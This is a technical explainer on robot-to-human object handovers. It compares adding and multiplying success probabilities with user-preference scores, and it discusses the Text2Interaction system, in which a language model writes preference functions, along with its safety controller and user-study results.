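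People can hold a screwdriver by its shaft with little danger of dropping it, so they may seldom have to choose between a secure grip and one that leaves the handle free for the receiver. A robot with a simple gripper may often have to choose. Human handovers are a good guide to what receivers should get, but they don't show how much extra risk of failure a robot should accept to provide it.

### Why "always offer the handle" is not enough

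People don't always leave the handle free when they hand over a tool. In Cini and colleagues' experiment, most givers kept hold of the screwdriver's handle when the receiver only had to put the tool down. A robot that always left the handle free would also gain little with objects like the mustard bottle, which people can use almost equally well however they receive it.

A robot that offers the handle must also choose which way the object faces. Cakmak and colleagues' planner pointed the mug's handle at the receiver but held the mug facing down. Eight of the ten participants preferred the learned pose, and some participants turned the mug upright as they took it from the planned pose.

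People usually like a handle to point towards them, but one that points straight at their eyes is foreshortened and hard to see. Ortenzi and colleagues note that a long tool's handle is most visible when it is angled away from the receiver. If the robot turns the handle sideways, it becomes easier to reach with one hand and harder with the other. A pose that suits a right-handed person may therefore be awkward for a left-handed one, and nearly everyone in these experiments was right-handed.

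The receiver's height and mobility also matter. One of Cakmak and colleagues' participants was 192 centimetres tall and had to bend for every handover, whichever method had chosen the pose. In the 2020 experiment, the robot held the drill's handle too high for some people, who had to shift their grip even though the handle was free. Other receivers, such as a mechanic lying under a car, can hardly move.

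People of similar build also behaved differently. In virtual reality, some participants reached for the handle even when the robot had almost hidden it. Others took whichever part was easiest to reach and were apparently content to adjust their grip later. A plan in which the robot grips the handle would be worse for the first group than for the second.

Most of the participants were also healthy adults, who are good at recovering from a poor handover. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that children do not plan their grips as well as adults until they are about nine or ten, and that adults with cerebral palsy or apraxia, a disorder of planned movement, plan theirs less consistently. These groups might benefit more from a well-presented object, but none of these handover experiments tested that.

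Sometimes a robot may do better to put an object on a table than to hand it over. Ortenzi and colleagues point out in their review of the field that using a table lets the receiver choose when and how to pick the object up, while passing it directly can save the receiver some movement. Someone with both hands full may prefer the table, but the mechanic under the car would rather be handed the tool.

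A robot that knows what the receiver will do next can settle some of these questions, and several systems choose their grip on that basis. But it can't infer from the next task that someone is left-handed or would rather have the tool left on the bench. It has to learn this by observing the person, asking them or using their feedback.

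## Adding or multiplying: two ways to combine success and preference

A robot's planner needs the user's preferences as a number it can combine with the chance of success, regardless of how the robot learns them. A preference function, F, takes the current state and a possible action and returns a number from 0 to 1, the estimated chance that the action is done the way the user wants.

The usual way to combine Q and F is to add them, with a weight that sets how much the preference counts. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) notes that researchers commonly model users' preferences as weighted sums because sums make planning and learning from feedback efficient. Thumm and colleagues instead multiply Q and F, a rule they derive from what it means for a user to be satisfied.

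### Deriving the product rule

A user is satisfied, in their definition, when a plan works and is also done as the user wanted. The probability of this is:

p(works and is as wanted) = p(works) × p(as wanted, given that it works)

The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds even if the two events are related. If 60 percent of handovers work, and the user likes 90 percent of the ones that work, the user is satisfied 54 percent of the time. The second factor covers only handovers that work, so F should not include the risk that the robot drops the tool, which Q already accounts for.

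Thumm and colleagues then split "as wanted" into the task, motion and control levels. A language model chooses the sequence of primitives and the controller settings before the planner searches for grips. The chance that the user likes those choices is the same for every grip the planner considers, so it is a constant in the formula and can't change which grip the planner picks. F therefore scores only the motion preferences. They also assume that the controller settings barely affect whether a skill works. They say this held in their experiments because the settings mainly changed the robot's speed and didn't change its path.

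The planner already multiplies Q-values to get a plan's chance of success. It can treat the motion preferences in the same way, because the user is satisfied with the whole motion only if every step is as they wanted. The derivation has five steps:

1. Split the probability into the chance that the first step is as wanted, and the chance that the remaining steps are, given that the first one was.
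2. Assume that the user's view of the first step doesn't depend on what the robot does later.
3. Predict the state after the first step, and treat that prediction as the only state that could follow.
4. Repeat from the new state until the plan ends.
5. Replace each of the resulting probabilities with F, the estimate of it.

For a plan with two skills, the score is Q₁ × F₁ × Q₂ × F₂, and each further skill multiplies it by another Q and F.

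### What the derivation assumes

The derivation relies on the Markov assumption, which here means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters. This is fairly safe for physical success, since whether a handover works depends mostly on where things are now, but less safe for preferences. For example, a user may not want the robot to touch the salad after it has handled raw chicken, and a state that lists only positions and sizes doesn't record what the robot has handled.

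The second step of the derivation can also fail. Thumm and colleagues found the assumption reasonable in their experiments but acknowledge that long tasks may have more complicated dependencies. Suppose a user wants a cup and a saucer side by side, and the robot puts the saucer down first. Whether the saucer is in a good place depends on where the cup will go. This case is easy to fix by leaving the saucer's F at 1 and scoring the preference when the robot places the cup, because the state then includes the positions of both objects. This works only if the state still shows what the robot did earlier.

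The third step replaces an average over all the states that might follow with a single prediction. This introduces little error if the predictions are accurate, and those Lin and colleagues used were accurate to within a millimetre. They also trained their transition models only on successful trials, which suits the product rule because the F for a handover should describe a handover that follows a successful pick.

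A single prediction can mislead when an action has two quite different outcomes. Suppose a screwdriver gripped by its thin shaft stays straight half the time and swivels between the robot's fingers the other half. If it stays straight, Q and F for the handover are both 0.9, and if it swivels, both are 0.1. The true chance of a satisfying handover is the average of 0.81 and 0.01, which is 0.41. A planner that predicts only the straight position would calculate 0.81. Thumm and colleagues report that their predicted states varied little, so they probably didn't have this problem, but a robot with a less secure gripper might.

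### Scoring the three screwdriver plans

A preprint of *Text2Interaction* by Thumm and colleagues gives Q and F values for the three ways of handing over the screwdriver. The table shows the scores each rule produces from these values, with the winning score in bold.

| | Handle plan | Rod plan | Tip plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q for the pick | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Q for the handover | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
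| F for the pick | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| F for the handover | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Success alone (Q × Q) | **0.8** | 0.12 | 0 |
| Sum of all four | 1.8 | 2.4 | **2.5** |
| Product of all four | 0 | 0.076 (**highest**) | 0 |

The tip plan has the higher sum even though its pick never works. Of its 2.5 points, 1.5 come from the handover, which the robot can't attempt until it is holding the screwdriver. The other point is for picking the screwdriver up in a way the user would like, which won't happen either. Adding counts each term in full whatever the others are, while multiplying by the pick's zero also reduces to zero everything that depends on the pick.

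The product is also the only one of the three scores that estimates something meaningful to a user. A score of 0.076 means the rod plan has about a 7.6 percent chance of giving the user a working handover of the kind they asked for. This score alone does not settle whether the plan is worth attempting, since the plan has only a 12 percent chance of working at all.

### Looking for a weight that works

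The sum in the table gives Q and F equal weight, and a designer who saw the robot reach for the tip would presumably lower the weight on F. Call that weight w. The three scores become:

- Handle plan: 1.8
- Rod plan: 0.8 + 1.6w
- Tip plan: 0.6 + 1.9w

The rod plan has to beat both of the others:

- It beats the handle plan if 0.8 + 1.6w > 1.8, which means w > 0.625.
- It beats the tip plan if 0.8 + 1.6w > 0.6 + 1.9w, which means w < 0.667.

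So the weights that work lie in a narrow range. At 0.6 the robot offers the metal end, and at 0.7 it tries to grip the tip. Thumm and colleagues object that adding preferences to success requires this kind of manual balancing.

The range also depends on the scene. If the robot's chance of picking up the screwdriver by the shaft were 0.5 instead of 0.2, any weight between about 0.44 and 1.67 would work, including equal weights. If that chance were 0.18, the rod plan would need a weight above 0.6375 to beat the handle plan and below 0.6 to beat the tip plan, so no weight would work.

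A weight that suits one object can therefore be wrong for another. Suppose the robot can hand over a mug in two ways, with the same values of Q and F at both steps. With a firm grip, Q is 0.95 and F is 0.4. With a more considerate grip, Q is 0.5 and F is 0.9. The considerate grip is more likely to satisfy the user (20 percent versus 14 percent), but the weighted sum ranks it higher only if w is above 0.9. No single weight selects the plan most likely to satisfy the user for both the mug and the screwdriver.

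Designers don't always have to find the weights by hand. Wilde and colleagues describe systems in which the robot learns them from users' demonstrations, choices between options or criticism of what it did. But learning the weights doesn't help when no suitable weight exists.

### Plans that no weight can reach

One could object that the sum in the table adds Q-values that ought to be multiplied. A more careful method would multiply the Q-values to get the plan's chance of success, multiply the F-values to get the chance that all its steps are as wanted, and then add the two products, with weight w on the second. That gives 0.8 for the handle plan, 0.12 + 0.63w for the rod plan and 0.9w for the tip plan.

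This is worse. The rod plan now beats the handle plan only if w is above 1.08, and beats the tip plan only if w is below 0.44. No value of w meets both conditions, so the robot never chooses the rod plan. As w rises, the robot switches from the handle plan to the tip plan at about 0.89.

We can see why by plotting each plan as a point on a chart, with its chance of success on the horizontal axis and its preference score on the vertical axis. The weight sets the slope of a straight line. If we slide that line in from the top right, the first plan it touches has the highest weighted sum. The handle plan is at the bottom right and the tip plan is at the top left. The rod plan is between them but slightly below and to the left of the line joining them, so the sliding line always touches one of the other two first.

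The rod plan is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other plan is better in one respect without being worse in the other. Mathematicians have long known that weighted sums can miss such plans. Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, show the same thing with a mobile robot that must trade path length against distance from obstacles. A route between the obstacles would match what the user wants, but no choice of weights in the sum makes the planner return it.

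Such gaps may be common in robotics. Wilde and colleagues explain that they can appear when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because the routes then fall into separate groups. Grips probably have similar gaps. A robot can hold a screwdriver by the handle or the shaft, but there is no gradual series of grips between them in which success falls smoothly as preference rises.

Both groups of researchers recommend a method called the weighted maximum. The planner measures how far each plan falls short of certain success and of a perfect preference score, multiplies the preference shortfall by a weight, and scores the plan by the larger of the two shortfalls. It then chooses the plan with the lowest score. The success and preference shortfalls are 0.2 and 1 for the handle plan, 0.88 and 0.37 for the rod plan, and 1 and 0.1 for the tip plan. The planner chooses the rod plan with any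 weight between 0.88 and 2.7, including a weight of 1, which counts both shortfalls equally.

With the right weight, the weighted maximum can select any Pareto-optimal plan, but someone has to find that weight. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) points out that each choice of weights gives only one trade-off, so exploring others means planning again. The weighted maximum can also take longer to optimize. When a robot plans a route on a map of connected points, it can find the best weighted sum in a manageable time, but finding the best weighted maximum is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large map. Kalavadia and colleagues made the search 10 to 100 times faster with an approximate method that repeatedly removes part of a route and replans it.

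Thumm and colleagues also compared adding and multiplying in simulated tasks where a robot arranges objects. The planner that multiplied Q and F had significantly higher preference scores than the one that added them, and its success rate was similar or higher. However, the sum gave Q and F equal weight, so the experiment doesn't show how a sum with well-tuned weights would have performed.

### The weights inside the product

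The product rule appears to need no weights, but it has some built in. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(Q × F) = log Q + log F

A planner that maximises the product therefore makes the same choices as one that maximises an equally weighted sum of logarithms. Multiplying log F by a weight w is the same as raising F to the power w, so changing the shape of F also changes how much preferences count.

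Suppose one action has a Q of 0.9 and an F of 0.5, and another has a Q of 0.6 and an F of 0.8. The products are 0.45 and 0.48, so the planner chooses the second action. If we replace each F with its square root, the products become 0.64 and 0.54, and the planner chooses the first. The two actions tie when each F is raised to the power of about 0.86.

Taking the square root of F keeps it between 0 and 1 and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, but it changes what F implies about users. If a score of 0.5 is correct, users should like half of the actions that get it, whereas the square-root version implies that they like 71 percent of them. In principle, a researcher could check which is right by asking people. This is the main advantage of the product rule over a weighted sum, where the weights are a matter of judgement.

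F may not be based on data about how often users are satisfied. In *Text2Interaction*, a language model writes F as a short piece of code, which can jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, rise in a straight line or follow a curve. Two reasonable programmers could choose different shapes for the same request, and the robot might then choose different grips.

When Lin and colleagues' planner builds a plan one skill at a time, it multiplies a language model's score for each skill by the chance that the skill will work. They found that the language model's scores dominated, so the planner passed over skills that were very likely to work when the language model scored another skill slightly higher. They dampened the language model's scores with a coefficient, which they chose by trial and error, much as a designer would tune the weights in a sum. A value of 0.3 worked well. If the coefficient is an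 exponent, as it usually is in this kind of formula, it shrinks a tenfold difference between two skills' scores to a twofold one.

### What a zero does

Under the product rule, a single zero makes a plan's whole score zero. This helps with the tip plan, but it also means that one mistake in a preference function can rule out a good plan. If a bug makes F return 0 for every grip, every plan scores 0, however well the robot could carry it out. With a sum, the same bug would remove only the preference terms, and the planner could still choose among the plans by their Q-values.

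Zeros can also make the search harder. If a request is so specific that every candidate in the first round of the cross-entropy method scores 0, the search has no basis for choosing among them. A sum would still favour candidates that score well on some of the terms. A preference function that rises gradually avoids much of this problem, because it gives a nearly acceptable grip a low score instead of 0.

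Multiplying success by preference gives no more credit for a screwdriver handed over the wrong way round than for one dropped on the floor. A single label that combines the two has the same effect. That is why, in the example, a plan with a 12 percent chance of working can beat one with an 80 percent chance.

### Overlapping preferences and longer plans

When a user has several preferences, multiplying their scores can count the same problem more than once. Suppose a user wants the handle to point towards them and to be easy to grab, and the robot's current grip meets each preference 70 percent of the time. If the handle is easy to grab exactly when it points towards the user, the grip meets both preferences 70 percent of the time, but the product is 49 percent. The planner then gives this aspect of the handover twice the weight it should have.

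The derivation allows for this in theory. F is meant to be the chance that a step is what the user wants, given that the earlier steps were, so it should be 1 for a preference that an earlier step has already guaranteed. But F takes only the current state and action as input, and whoever writes it may not think to leave out preferences that another function already covers.

With two preferences, the error is usually small. The rod plan has F-values of 0.7 and 0.9, so the chance that both steps are as wanted must be between 0.6 and 0.7, and the product is 0.63. With ten preferences that have F-values of 0.9 each, the product is 0.35, but the true chance could be as high as 0.9 if they all fail together, or as low as 0 if exactly one fails each time.

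Each additional skill also multiplies a plan's score by two numbers that are at most 1, so longer plans tend to score lower. This is right for Q, because each extra skill can fail, but it is right for F only if the user minds the extra steps. If the user doesn't mind the robot putting the screwdriver down and picking it up again to get a better grip, F should be 1 for both steps. If the function returns 0.9 by default, those two steps reduce the plan's score by 19 percent, and the robot may choose a shorter plan that the user likes less.

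A sum has the opposite fault of favoring longer plans. Each skill can contribute as many as two points, so a plan with four mediocre skills can outscore one with two excellent ones, and a robot could raise its score by picking up and putting down objects unnecessarily. Thumm and colleagues fixed the sequence of skills for each task in advance when they compared the two rules in simulation, so neither effect could influence their results.

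### How accurate Q and F have to be

Some kinds of error don't change how the product rule ranks plans. If F is always half of what it should be, all plans with the same number of skills lose the same proportion of their score, so their ranking stays the same. Errors matter when they change some plans' scores by a larger proportion than others.

In the screwdriver example, the errors would have to be fairly large for another plan to overtake the rod plan. The handle plan does so only if its F-values are above about 0.31 at both steps instead of 0. The tip plan does so if the Q for its pick is above 0.14 instead of 0. An error of that size is possible, since Q-functions can give high scores to actions unlike those in their training data, and gripping a screwdriver by its end may well be such an action.

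Searching for the highest product also makes errors in F more likely to affect the planner's choice, just as searching for the highest Q makes it more likely to pick an action whose Q is overestimated. A preference function that checks only whether the handle points towards the user would give the highest score to a handover at ankle height. A planner that samples thousands of candidates may well find that handover, and will choose it if the robot is slightly less likely to drop the screwdriver there.

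## From a user's instruction to a plan: the Text2Interaction system

The product rule needs a preference function for every step of a plan. According to Thumm and colleagues, earlier methods needed more than ten inputs from a person to learn a preference. Their system, Text2Interaction, works from one instruction, which a large language model turns into short pieces of code that score the robot's possible actions. The planner can use this code immediately because the robot doesn't have to relearn any of its skills.

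Several earlier systems also had language models write scoring code for robots, but they used the code to train or produce individual skills. Text2Interaction uses such code to score whole sequences of skills.

### What the language model writes

When the user asks for the screwdriver and wants to be able to grab it comfortably, the language model returns:

- a task plan, which here is to pick up the screwdriver and hand it over
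- a controller for each step, with settings from a ready-made list
- a preference function for each step, written in Python.

The first preference function estimates whether the robot has picked up the screwdriver by the rod, and the second whether it is offering the handle to the user. The user mentioned neither part, so the language model has to work out that someone can grab a screwdriver comfortably if the handle is free, and that the robot should therefore hold the rod.

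The researchers put the information the language model needs into a long prompt. A fixed opening explains the terms, lists the robot's primitives and specifies the answer format. The prompt then lists some ready-made functions that the model can use as building blocks, followed by a few worked examples, each with an instruction, a scene description and a complete answer. The new instruction comes last, with its own scene description. That description specifies which direction counts as left, since a person facing the robot across a table has left and right reversed.

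In their experiments, Thumm and colleagues included the task plan and the controller settings in the prompt, so the model only had to write the preference functions. They explain that earlier work had already studied task-level preferences extensively. Because the prompt supplied the controller settings, the experiments don't show how well a language model chooses them.

### Turning a wish into a number

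The building blocks do the geometry and convert the result into a number from 0 to 1:

| Building block | What it returns |
|---|---|
| Pose | An object's position and orientation, relative to the room or to something else, such as the gripper |
| Distance | How far apart two objects are, in all directions or only in chosen ones |
| Angle | How far one object is turned relative to another, or how far it points away from a target |
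| Threshold | 1 if a measurement reaches a set value, otherwise 0 |
| Linear | 0 below one value, 1 above a second value, and a straight line in between |
| Normal curve | An S-shaped rise from 0 to 1, with a chosen midpoint and steepness |
| AND, OR | The chance that both of two conditions hold, or that at least one does |

The threshold, linear and normal-curve functions also work in reverse, giving small measurements high scores. A function for the handover could measure the angle between the screwdriver's handle and the direction to the user, and give a score near 1 when that angle is small.

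Preference functions can also use the predicted state after the action. This matters because a pick's parameters specify where the gripper goes, but the user cares about where the handle ends up.

Thumm and colleagues illustrate this with the instruction to place an object to the left of a blue box. The language model could write a function that works as follows:

1. Look up the position of the blue box in the current state.
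2. Predict the state after the robot has placed the object, and look up the object's position there.
3. Calculate how far to the left of the box the object would be, ignoring its height and how far forward or back it is.
4. Return 0 if the object would not be to the left at all, 1 if it would be at least 10 centimetres to the left, and a proportionate value in between.

If d is the distance to the left in centimetres, then F = d/10 for d between 0 and 10. A placement 3 centimetres to the left scores 0.3, and one 12 centimetres to the left scores 1.

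The user said only "left", so the distance of 10 centimetres is a guess at what the user would like, but it affects the robot's choice as much as the user's own words do. Suppose the robot can place the object 4 centimetres to the left with a Q of 0.95, or 10 centimetres to the left, in a more crowded spot, with a Q of 0.6. The products are 0.38 and 0.6, so the robot takes the riskier spot. If the function had reached 1 at 4 centimetres, the products would be 0.95 and 0.6, and the robot would take the safer one. The second function would better serve a user who only wanted the object on the correct side of the box.

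The function also gives the highest score to an object half a metre to the left of the box and at the far edge of the table. Most people who ask for something to the left of a box probably want it next to the box. The language model could add a second condition, that the object is near the box, and join the two with AND. It doesn't need to add a condition to stop the object from hitting the box, because a placement that does so already has a low Q.

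AND multiplies two probabilities. OR adds them and subtracts their product to avoid double-counting the cases where both conditions hold. Both calculations are correct only if the conditions are independent. When two wishes overlap, the AND score is too low, as the previous section explained, and the OR score is too high. For example, if a grip meets each of two wishes 70 percent of the time, and always meets both or neither, the chance that it meets at least one is 70 percent, but OR gives 91 percent.

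### Searching whole plans, then single steps

Once the code is written, the planner searches for the actions that maximize the product of Q and F over the whole plan. Thumm and colleagues call this strategy shooting, a term from Text2Motion. The language model first generates a complete sequence of primitives, and the planner then works out the details of all the steps together.

Shooting fails if the sequence itself is wrong. Suppose the screwdriver is lying so that the robot can grip it only by the handle. Every version of "pick, then hand over" then scores 0, because none leaves the handle free. The robot would have to put the screwdriver down in a different position and pick it up again, but the plan doesn't include those steps.

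When the best score is 0, the system switches to what Thumm and colleagues call greedy search and chooses only the next step:

1. The language model proposes several primitives that could come next.
2. Each primitive gets a score for how probable the language model finds its description as the next step.
3. The language model writes one set of controller settings and one preference function for each primitive.
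4. The planner searches for the best action for each primitive, multiplies the language model's score by F and Q, and picks the primitive and action with the highest product.

The system then returns to shooting from the new state. In step 3, it could consider several controller settings for each primitive, but the researchers found that generating all the combinations would take too long.

Agia reports that, in Text2Motion, combining the two strategies outperformed either one alone. The planner tries shooting first, and greedy search is more reliable when only a few of many possible plans work. That finding concerns physical success, however, and greedy search has another weakness when the user has preferences. In shooting, the language model has the full plan when it writes each preference function, so it can take into account which grips matter to the user. Without a full plan, as in greedy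 search, the model might write a function that requires a grip on the rod for a pick whose only purpose is to turn the screwdriver round.

A score of exactly 0 is also a crude signal that a plan needs different steps. Threshold and linear functions can return 0, but a normal curve only gets very close to it. If the preference functions use normal curves, a hopeless plan could score one in a million, and a planner that followed the rule literally would carry it out. If a bug in a preference function produces the 0, the system looks for different steps even though the function is the problem.

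### A safety controller outside the score

Text2Interaction leaves safety to the controller, which moves the arm along the planned path and can slow or stop it regardless of the plan's score. Neither Q nor F measures whether the robot might hurt someone. If safety were another factor in the product, the planner could accept a small risk of injury in exchange for a better chance of success.

The controller uses reachability analysis, a way of calculating everywhere that something could be within a given time. For each short interval ahead, it works out all the space that the robot's body could occupy, allowing for disturbances, and all the space that the person's body could occupy. If these spaces don't overlap, the robot continues. If they do, it slows down. There are three versions of the controller:

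- The stop version brings the robot to a complete halt before it could touch anyone.
- The contact version lets the robot move at low speed close to a person, so that the two can touch.
- The compliant version keeps contact forces low by letting the robot's hand give way when someone pushes against it. It is meant for slow, short movements.

A controller also has settings for maximum speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), and for stiffness and damping. The language model picks from five presets rather than choosing these numbers itself: one for work in which the robot and the person don't interact, one for high-risk situations, and three for users with different amounts of experience. So if the language model misreads an instruction, the robot may move more briskly than the user would like, but it must still stay within the limits of the controller in use.

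The guarantee depends on the calculation's assumptions, including how fast a person can move. It also covers only collisions between the robot and a person, not other accidents, such as the robot dropping a screwdriver on someone's foot.

A cautious controller can make a robot very slow around people, and Thumm later worked with other researchers to reduce this slowdown. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) distinguishes contacts in which the robot could clamp part of the body, for example against a table, from those in which the person is free to move away. People can tolerate much higher forces in the second kind. The framework determines which kind of contact could occur and keeps the robot's kinetic energy below the pain and injury thresholds for that part of the body. The robot can therefore move faster when clamping isn't possible. In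 the experiments, the robot performed significantly better than with earlier methods and still met the safety limits.

A more recent project applies a similar controller to diffusion policies, which are models that learn to generate robot movements from large sets of demonstrations. Its abstract appears on *Jakob Thumm*, a profile page from Stanford's Autonomous Systems Lab. When a safety mechanism pushes a robot off its intended path, the robot can end up in situations that its training didn't cover, so the researchers have it brake along its planned path instead. Their method achieved up to 68 percent better task success than safety methods that react by changing the movement. The project concerns safety, not preferences, but it suggests that the separate guarantee could still hold for newer kinds of robot models.

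### Handing a screwdriver to 18 people

Thumm and colleagues tested the system with a Franka Research 3, a robot arm common in laboratories, which picked up a screwdriver from a desk and handed it to the participant. Sixteen of the 18 participants had previous experience in robotics. The study had four stages:

1. Participants saw the safety controller at work with the beginner, intermediate and expert presets, each faster than the one before, and chose one for the rest of the session.
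2. In the second and third stages, they took the screwdriver from two versions of the robot. The baseline scored plans by success alone, as Text2Motion does. The other version multiplied success by preference functions that the language model had written in advance, from an instruction to point the handle towards the user so that they could grab it comfortably.
3. In the fourth stage, participants gave the robot instructions of their own. The language model wrote new preference functions on the spot, and the robot carried out the handover.

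Seventeen participants (94 percent) preferred the version with the prepared instruction to the baseline, and 15 (83 percent) agreed that the system integrated their preferences into the robot's plan. Fifteen also found it easy to tell the robot what they wanted. Twelve (67 percent) preferred the version with their own instruction to the one with the prepared instruction.

After each of the last three stages, participants answered the same five questions on a five-point scale. The table shows where the researchers reported a statistically significant advantage over the baseline.

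| Participants' rating of the robot | Prepared instruction | Own instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | p ≤ 0.005 | none reported |
| Cooperativeness | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.005 |
| Understanding of their goals | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.025 |
| Comfort | p ≤ 0.025 | p ≤ 0.025 |
| Trustworthiness | p ≤ 0.05 | none reported |

Asking five questions gives five chances for a difference to look significant by luck. A common correction divides the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of questions, which gives 0.01. Three of the five advantages for the prepared instruction meet this stricter cut-off, but only cooperativeness does for participants' own instructions. The p-values also don't measure how large the differences were.

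Participants' preference for the prepared instruction over the baseline is unlikely to be due to chance, and it fits the results of the earlier handover experiments. But the prepared instruction explicitly asked for the handle and the baseline never received that request, so the study compares a robot that acts on a preference with one that has no information about it. A planner that added Q and F with a suitable weight, or a fixed rule to grip screwdrivers by the rod, might have produced the same handover. To show that multiplying works better than adding, the researchers would have had to give participants a third robot that used the same preference functions in a sum.

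The result for participants' own instructions is weaker. If people had chosen between the two versions at random, 12 or more of the 18 would have picked their own about one time in eight. The fourth stage also came last, after participants had taken the screwdriver several times. People may also like a robot better when it has just done what they told it to. Still, the language model had to write these functions during the session, from wording the researchers hadn't chosen, and most participants were happy with the outcome.

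The participants' choice of presets gives limited evidence about control preferences. Half chose the intermediate preset, half chose the expert one, and nobody chose the beginner one, which was the slowest. However, only a third said they had a preference about the safety mode. Thumm and colleagues conclude that most users may be indifferent, but that robots should still allow for those who aren't. Only two participants were new to robotics, so the study can't show whether beginners would want the preset designed for them.

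All of these results come from questionnaires, so they don't show how often the robot dropped the screwdriver or whether people could start work sooner.

### Comparing the rules in simulation

The simulation test compared different ways of combining success and preference. Thumm and colleagues designed 15 tasks in which a robot had to arrange objects according to an instruction. For each task, they gave the language model three other tasks as worked examples and had it write the preference functions. They did this three times per task, choosing new examples at random each time, for a total of 45 trials. They ran each trial 100 times with the objects in random starting positions.

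They also wrote a preference function for every step by hand and treated these functions as the correct ones. Four planners then did the tasks:

- The oracle multiplied Q by the handwritten functions.
- Text2Interaction multiplied Q by the language model's functions.
- The success-only planner multiplied the Q-values and ignored preferences.
- The additive planner summed Q and the language model's functions.

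The researchers scored each planner's actions with the handwritten functions. Text2Interaction got significantly higher preference scores than the success-only and additive planners. In their preprint, Thumm and colleagues describe Text2Interaction as twice as preferable as the baseline at the same success rate.

The preprint describes Text2Interaction's success rate as about the same as or higher than that of both baselines, while the project page mentions minor reductions. A small reduction would be expected, at least relative to the success-only planner, because that planner already chooses the actions with the highest estimated chance of success. A planner that also considers preferences can have a higher success rate only through luck or errors in the Q-values.

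Only the comparison between Text2Interaction and the additive planner isolates the product rule, because both used functions written by the language model. It is the paper's most direct evidence for multiplying, but the sum used equal weights, so the result is limited as evidence about sums in general.

Comparing Text2Interaction with the oracle isolates the quality of the language model's code, because both combine scores by multiplying them. The 100 runs per trial vary the objects' starting positions but not the preference functions, so the evidence about the language model comes from only 45 attempts at 15 instructions. All the instructions concerned arranging objects, as did the worked examples in the prompts, so the system was tested only on new requests of a familiar type.

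The language model's functions ran without errors in every trial, which is useful for planning, but a function can run and still be wrong. If the function for the blue box had the direction of "left" reversed, it would still return plausible numbers, and the robot would put the object on the right. The planner would not detect the mistake, because Q measures only whether the object ends up resting stably. The researchers could detect such errors by comparing the functions with handwritten ones. A robot in someone's kitchen would have no handwritten functions for comparison, so the user would discover the mistake by seeing where the robot puts the object.

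### Vague, unfamiliar and unspoken wishes

Text2Interaction did worst with vague requests, such as placing an object as far to the left of the table as possible. A preference function has to score every position on the table, and there are many reasonable ways to do so. Suppose the left edge is 50 centimetres from the middle. One function might rise steadily from 0 in the middle to 1 at the edge, while another gives a 1 to any position more than 25 centimetres left of the middle.

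The robot's choice can depend on which function it gets. Suppose it can place the object 30 centimetres to the left with a Q of 0.95, or 45 centimetres to the left, where the object might tip over the edge, with a Q of 0.7. With the first function, the products are 0.57 and 0.63, so the robot chooses 45 centimetres. With the second, they are 0.95 and 0.7, so it chooses 30. If the handwritten function is of the first type and the language model writes the second, the language model gets a lower score for an interpretation that some users might share. The preference scores therefore measure agreement with the researchers' interpretation, which may not be the user's.

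A more serious problem arises when a request is unlike any of the examples in the prompt. Thumm and colleagues report that if the prompt includes the screwdriver handover, the language model writes reasonable functions for handing over an ice cream, but not for folding a piece of paper into a square. The building blocks probably contribute to this failure, because they describe an object by its position and orientation, which don't show whether the paper has been folded.

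In such cases, the model tends to make up a function when it should return an empty one. An empty function would be far less harmful, because the planner could treat F as 1 everywhere and maximise the chance of success, and the robot could tell the user that it hadn't understood the request. With a made-up function, the robot may accept a lower chance of success to satisfy a preference the user doesn't have. The researchers suggest detecting requests that are too far from the examples, or training a language model on a large collection of preferences.

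Speed was another limitation. A query to the January 2024 version of GPT-4 that the researchers used took 29 seconds on average, which is a long time for a user to wait for a screwdriver, and a plan that needs greedy search requires further queries. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so speed is probably the least important of the limitations today. A better model would also make fewer coding mistakes, but it couldn't tell from the word "left" alone how many centimetres a user has in mind.

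Some of the waiting can happen before the job starts. *ProVox* (2025) describes a system in which users tell a language-model planner their goals and teach it behaviours in advance. One user, hesitant to trust the robot, split picking and placing into two commands. The first moved the robot's hand above the object without grasping it, and the second completed the movement. The planner then used what each person had taught it to suggest helpful actions during the task. These preferences concern which behaviours the robot offers and how it divides up the work, whereas Text2Interaction's functions mostly score grips and placements, so a robot could use both.

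Text2Interaction also assumes that users put everything they want into words. People passing things to each other use other cues too, such as an outstretched hand or a glance at where something should go. Thumm and colleagues propose adding gesture recognition and models that interpret images as well as text.

A user's past behaviour may also reveal preferences the user has never stated. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) tests whether models can infer these preferences. In one condition, the model has to name the preference. In another, it receives the inferred preference and has to write a plan that respects it. In a third, it has to plan directly from the observed behaviour. Separating the conditions lets researchers tell whether a bad plan comes from misjudging the user or from failing to act on a correct judgement. The oracle in the simulation test similarly separates errors in the preference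 functions from errors in the planning.

Text2Interaction could in principle take an inferred preference as its instruction. But if the inference were wrong, the language model would write code for a preference the user doesn't have, and the planner would give that code the same weight as code written from a spoken request.

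## Choosing the grasp from what the receiver will do next

Text2Interaction's planner accepts a lower chance of success when the user gains enough. Many handover systems are designed to avoid this trade-off. They first list grips that should work, then choose among them according to what the receiver will do with the object, without considering the chance of success again.

Zhang, Dhafer and colleagues, in *Intent-Handover*, use a particularly plain version of this rule. Their robot starts with a stored set of grips for each object. It discards a grip if the object is too wide for the gripper at that point, or if the gripper would close on the part the person needs. It then gives each remaining grip a cost:

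cost = cos θ − d

Here θ is the angle between the gripper's direction of approach and the predicted direction of the receiver's hand, and d is the distance between gripper and hand. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when the gripper and hand approach from opposite sides. The robot uses the grip with the lowest cost, which keeps its fingers away from the person's. The formula doesn't include the chance that the grip will hold.

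Filtering the grips and then ranking those that pass has a practical advantage over the product rule, because the preference score only has to put the grips in the right order. The product rule needs a score that accurately estimates how often users are satisfied.

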